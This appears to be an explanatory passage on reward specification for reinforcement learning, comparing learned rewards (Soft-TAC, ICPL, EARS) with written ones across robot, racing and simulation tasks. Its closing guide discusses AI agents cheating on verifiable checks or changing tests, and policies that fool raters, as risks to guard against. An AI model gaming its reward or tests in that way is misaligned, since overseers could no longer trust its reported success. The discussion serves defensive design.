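Soft-TAC almost ignores the most surprising judgments, much as Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers does, so both can discount a judgment that was correct. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for very large α, labeling errors don't change which reward is best as long as every comparison is more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly. Soft-TAC can therefore handle occasional mistakes, but not a robot hand that fools most raters.

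On three standard tasks, the researchers used real people's judgments. The programs trained on the default written rewards did best every time:

| Task | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC | Written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Hopper, average return | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |
| Reacher, average return | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |

None of the differences between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy was statistically significant. For Hopper and Reacher, the written reward had an advantage because it was also the measure of success. Still, anyone who already has a good written reward would lose a lot by replacing it with a reward learned by either method.

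The results were better in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. The reward was a weighted sum of features, and for fast driving the researchers learned only the weight on progress along the track and left the others as they were. They trained programs to drive all 552 of the game's cars around the Sarthe circuit:

| Reward | Weight on progress | Average lap time | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
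| Written by hand | 1.0 | 276.0 seconds | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 seconds | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 seconds | 1.2 |

Some of the comparisons didn't fit any value of the weight. With cross-entropy, these comparisons cancelled out the effect of the rest, and the weight stopped at 0.5. They had little effect with Soft-TAC.

Soft-TAC could also produce different driving styles. It learned a weight of 2.7 for overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions from 118 comparisons that favoured aggressive driving. It learned no reward for overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4 from comparisons that favoured timid driving. The aggressive programs tried to overtake more often, left the track more often and had more collisions than the timid ones. They also finished in better positions, though not significantly better than programs trained on the standard reward.

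However, the researchers labelled the 1,429 comparisons for fast driving by lap time, and the others by measures such as collisions, rather than asking people to watch the races and choose a favourite. They also didn't compare Soft-TAC with a programmer who tried a few different weights. With only one number to set, that programmer might have found 7.0 fairly quickly.

### A language model writes, people choose

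People can also leave the formula to a language model and judge the results. In-Context Preference Learning, which Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ICPL*, works like this:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each one and makes six videos.
3. A person picks the best and the worst video.
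4. The language model sees which rewards produced them, along with data from training, and writes six new ones.

In each round, choosing the best of six videos takes five comparisons and choosing the worst of the other five takes four, so five rounds take 45. The person then picks the best of the five winners, which takes four more, for a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues first simulated the person's choices on nine robot tasks. Two were so easy that every method got the top score. On the other seven, ICPL with 49 comparisons beat three methods that learned a reward model from scratch with 15,000. The table shows three of these tasks:

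| Task | Best method from scratch, 15,000 comparisons | Language model alone, no comparisons | ICPL, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Robot hand | 0.3 | 9.5 | 13.2 |

The language model itself accounts for much of this success, as the middle column shows. It had access to the task and the simulator's code, and the best of the 30 rewards it wrote without feedback already beat the learned rewards. Choosing between videos improved the results further. When five volunteers made the choices instead of a simulation, ICPL beat the language model alone in three of five tasks, with smaller gains.

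People mattered more when the aim was to make a humanoid robot "jump like a real human". The language model's rewards often led the robot to lift one leg and push off with the other, which gets it off the ground but looks odd. In the first round, a volunteer instead preferred a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. In later rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Yu and colleagues showed 20 other people this jump and the best one from the language model alone, in random order, and 17 preferred the volunteer-guided jump. This is a fairer test than the one for Hopper's backflip, where the judges included the people whose ratings had trained it, but it still compares only two videos.

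ICPL uses more computing to reduce the number of human judgments it needs. Every round trains six new policies, and the volunteers had to wait several hours between choices. The method also needs behaviour that people can judge from a video. The researchers left out a robot dog that had to follow random commands, because viewers couldn't tell whether it was obeying. But the final reward is a program that a developer can read and edit.

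### Asking about outcomes that never happened

Training a policy just to have something to compare takes a lot of computation, and with real patients or cars it can be dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid this training by asking about imagined trajectories. In the first of the two stages of their method, EARS, one language model plays the part of the people affected and another acts as facilitator. The models exchange messages about what matters and generate a few features, each written as a short program with a likely range of values. For COVID restrictions, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules.

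The system then makes up outcomes by picking a random total for each feature within its range. It looks for a pair on which the rewards that still fit the earlier answers disagree most, and asks which outcome is better. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. Suppose the question is:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cases | 400 | 600 |
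| Days of strict lockdown | 100 | 40 |

Someone who prefers B accepts 200 more critical cases to avoid 60 days of lockdown. If the reward is a weighted sum, one critical case must count for less than 0.3 days of lockdown. Further questions narrow down the weights.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the pandemic, insulin and highway simulations, with two different true rewards for each. They used TAC to measure how closely each learned reward agreed with the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. For comparison, they asked a language model to write the whole reward. For insulin dosing that puts the patient's health first, the written reward scored only 0.27 with a realistic description of the aims and 0.21 with a very detailed one. When a language model answered EARS's questions from the same descriptions, the learned rewards scored 0.85 and 0.84. So a language model that couldn't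 turn a description into a good formula could still use it to compare outcomes, as people often can.

On the highway, writing the reward directly did better than EARS for one of the two true rewards. It scored 0.27, while EARS scored about zero from the same realistic description. Both approaches did well for the other, simpler reward.

No human raters have tried EARS yet, and all the answers came from a language model or the true reward. Some imagined outcomes may be physically impossible, and the researchers don't know whether people can compare them sensibly. The researchers also didn't train policies on the learned rewards, and in Lunar Lander a fairly high TAC didn't guarantee a landing on the pad.

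### Choosing a source

The best source of reward depends on what a program can check and what people can see:

| Task | Example | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check the result | Code that must pass tests | A verifiable reward | Cheating on the check |
| People recognise success but can't define it | A backflip | Comparisons, or a choice between rewards that a language model wrote | Behaviour that only looks right |
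| Each judgment is slow or needs an expert | Insulin dosing | A written reward with learned corrections, or a rubric | Faults that the expert never sees |
| People disagree about the aim | Pandemic restrictions | A written reward with visible weights | Who sets the weights |

Where a check covers most of the task, human ratings would be slower and less accurate. Developers should hide some of the tests and prevent the agent from changing any of them. It also makes sense to have people read some of the attempts that earned full reward, since any successful cheats will be among them. A sample of 100 has about a 55 percent chance of including a cheat that occurs in 0.8 percent of such attempts, and would almost certainly include one that occurs in a third.

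Comparisons are most useful when nobody has a good formula and a person can judge an attempt in seconds. They are a poor replacement for a written reward that already works, as the Hopper and Lunar Lander results show. A written penalty is better for things raters can't see, such as the strain on a robot's joints.

An expert who needs five minutes per judgment can compare 12 pairs in an hour, whereas an hour spent writing a reward function or rubric affects every output. So it is reasonable to write down what the expert can already explain and save comparisons for cases where the resulting behaviour looks wrong.

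Many tasks need several sources of reward. A coding agent could earn points for passing tests and for writing code that people find readable, and lose points for deleting files that belong to someone else. The developer then has to decide how much each part counts, and the GPT-4o update suggests that this weighting needs testing too.

When people disagree about the aim, more data of any kind won't resolve the disagreement. But a written reward that sets how many days of lockdown are worth one critical case at least gives people a specific trade-off to object to. A developer could also put questions like those in EARS to each group separately and publish the different weights. Each group could then have its own chatbot policy, but a city can have only one set of pandemic restrictions at a time, so somebody still has to choose the weights for it.
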